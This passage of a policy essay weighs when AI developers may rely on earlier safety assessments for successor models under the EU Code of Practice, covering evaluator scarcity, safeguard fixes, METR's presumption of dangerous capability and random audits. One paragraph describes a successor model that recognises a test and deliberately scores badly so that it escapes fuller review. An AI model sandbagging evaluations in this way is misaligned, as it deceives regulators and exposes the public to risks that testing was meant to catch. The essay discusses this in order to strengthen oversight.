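Samwald and colleagues justify lighter treatment by proportionality, arguing that companies should examine large risks closely and need not repeat work that is still valid. The time involved makes this a serious argument. Evaluating six releases a year for 20 business days each would take 120 business days, about half a working year, for one product line. Qualified outside evaluators are also scarce enough that the Code provides for companies that search for one and fail. If every small update needed an outside evaluation, evaluators would have less time for the models most likely to be dangerous.

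A rule requiring a full assessment for every change could also delay safety improvements. When a company discovers a way around its model's safeguards, it should be able to release a fix within days. Under such a rule, it might leave the weakness in place for weeks, or save up many changes for one large release that would be harder to evaluate.

The case for relying on an earlier assessment is most convincing when the new model is a smaller version of the assessed one. If outsiders found that the larger model could not help someone build a weapon, and the smaller one does worse on every relevant test, then the smaller one probably cannot help either. The case is less convincing if the larger model had the dangerous knowledge but reliably refused to share it, because a less capable model may also be worse at refusing.

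Companies can carry over a finding of danger with much less evidence than a finding of safety. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) presumes that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability in biology if it performs about as well on the relevant benchmarks as Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent or Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, whose developers had taken precautions against that possibility. A developer can overturn the presumption with better evidence. Wrongly presuming danger leads to unnecessary precautions, whereas wrongly finding a model safe could expose the public to harm.

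One objection to lighter reassessment is that a company wanting to release a model also decides whether the change is material. If it decides that the change is not material, it avoids review by outsiders who might have disagreed. The European status removes external evaluation when the company knows of no important difference, but external evaluation is partly meant to find differences the company does not know about.

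If the rules limit only increases in benchmark scores, a successor that recognises a test and deliberately does badly will look more eligible for the status. Samwald and colleagues require companies to use methods that reduce this risk, such as fine-tuning the model to reveal what it can do. But a company that finds a lower score has little reason to investigate it. An unexplained fall in score should count against the status until the company can show that the successor really is less capable.

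Much of the disagreement depends on whether quick tests predict the results of a full assessment. Regulators and companies could measure this, starting with the deeper dives that OpenAI describes. The AI Office could randomly choose models that had received the similarly safe status and ask outsiders to evaluate them in full. If 29 evaluations all supported the companies' decisions, the office could claim with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 in 10 of these decisions were wrong. A single product line with six releases a year would take almost five years to provide 29 cases, so the office would have to combine results from several companies.
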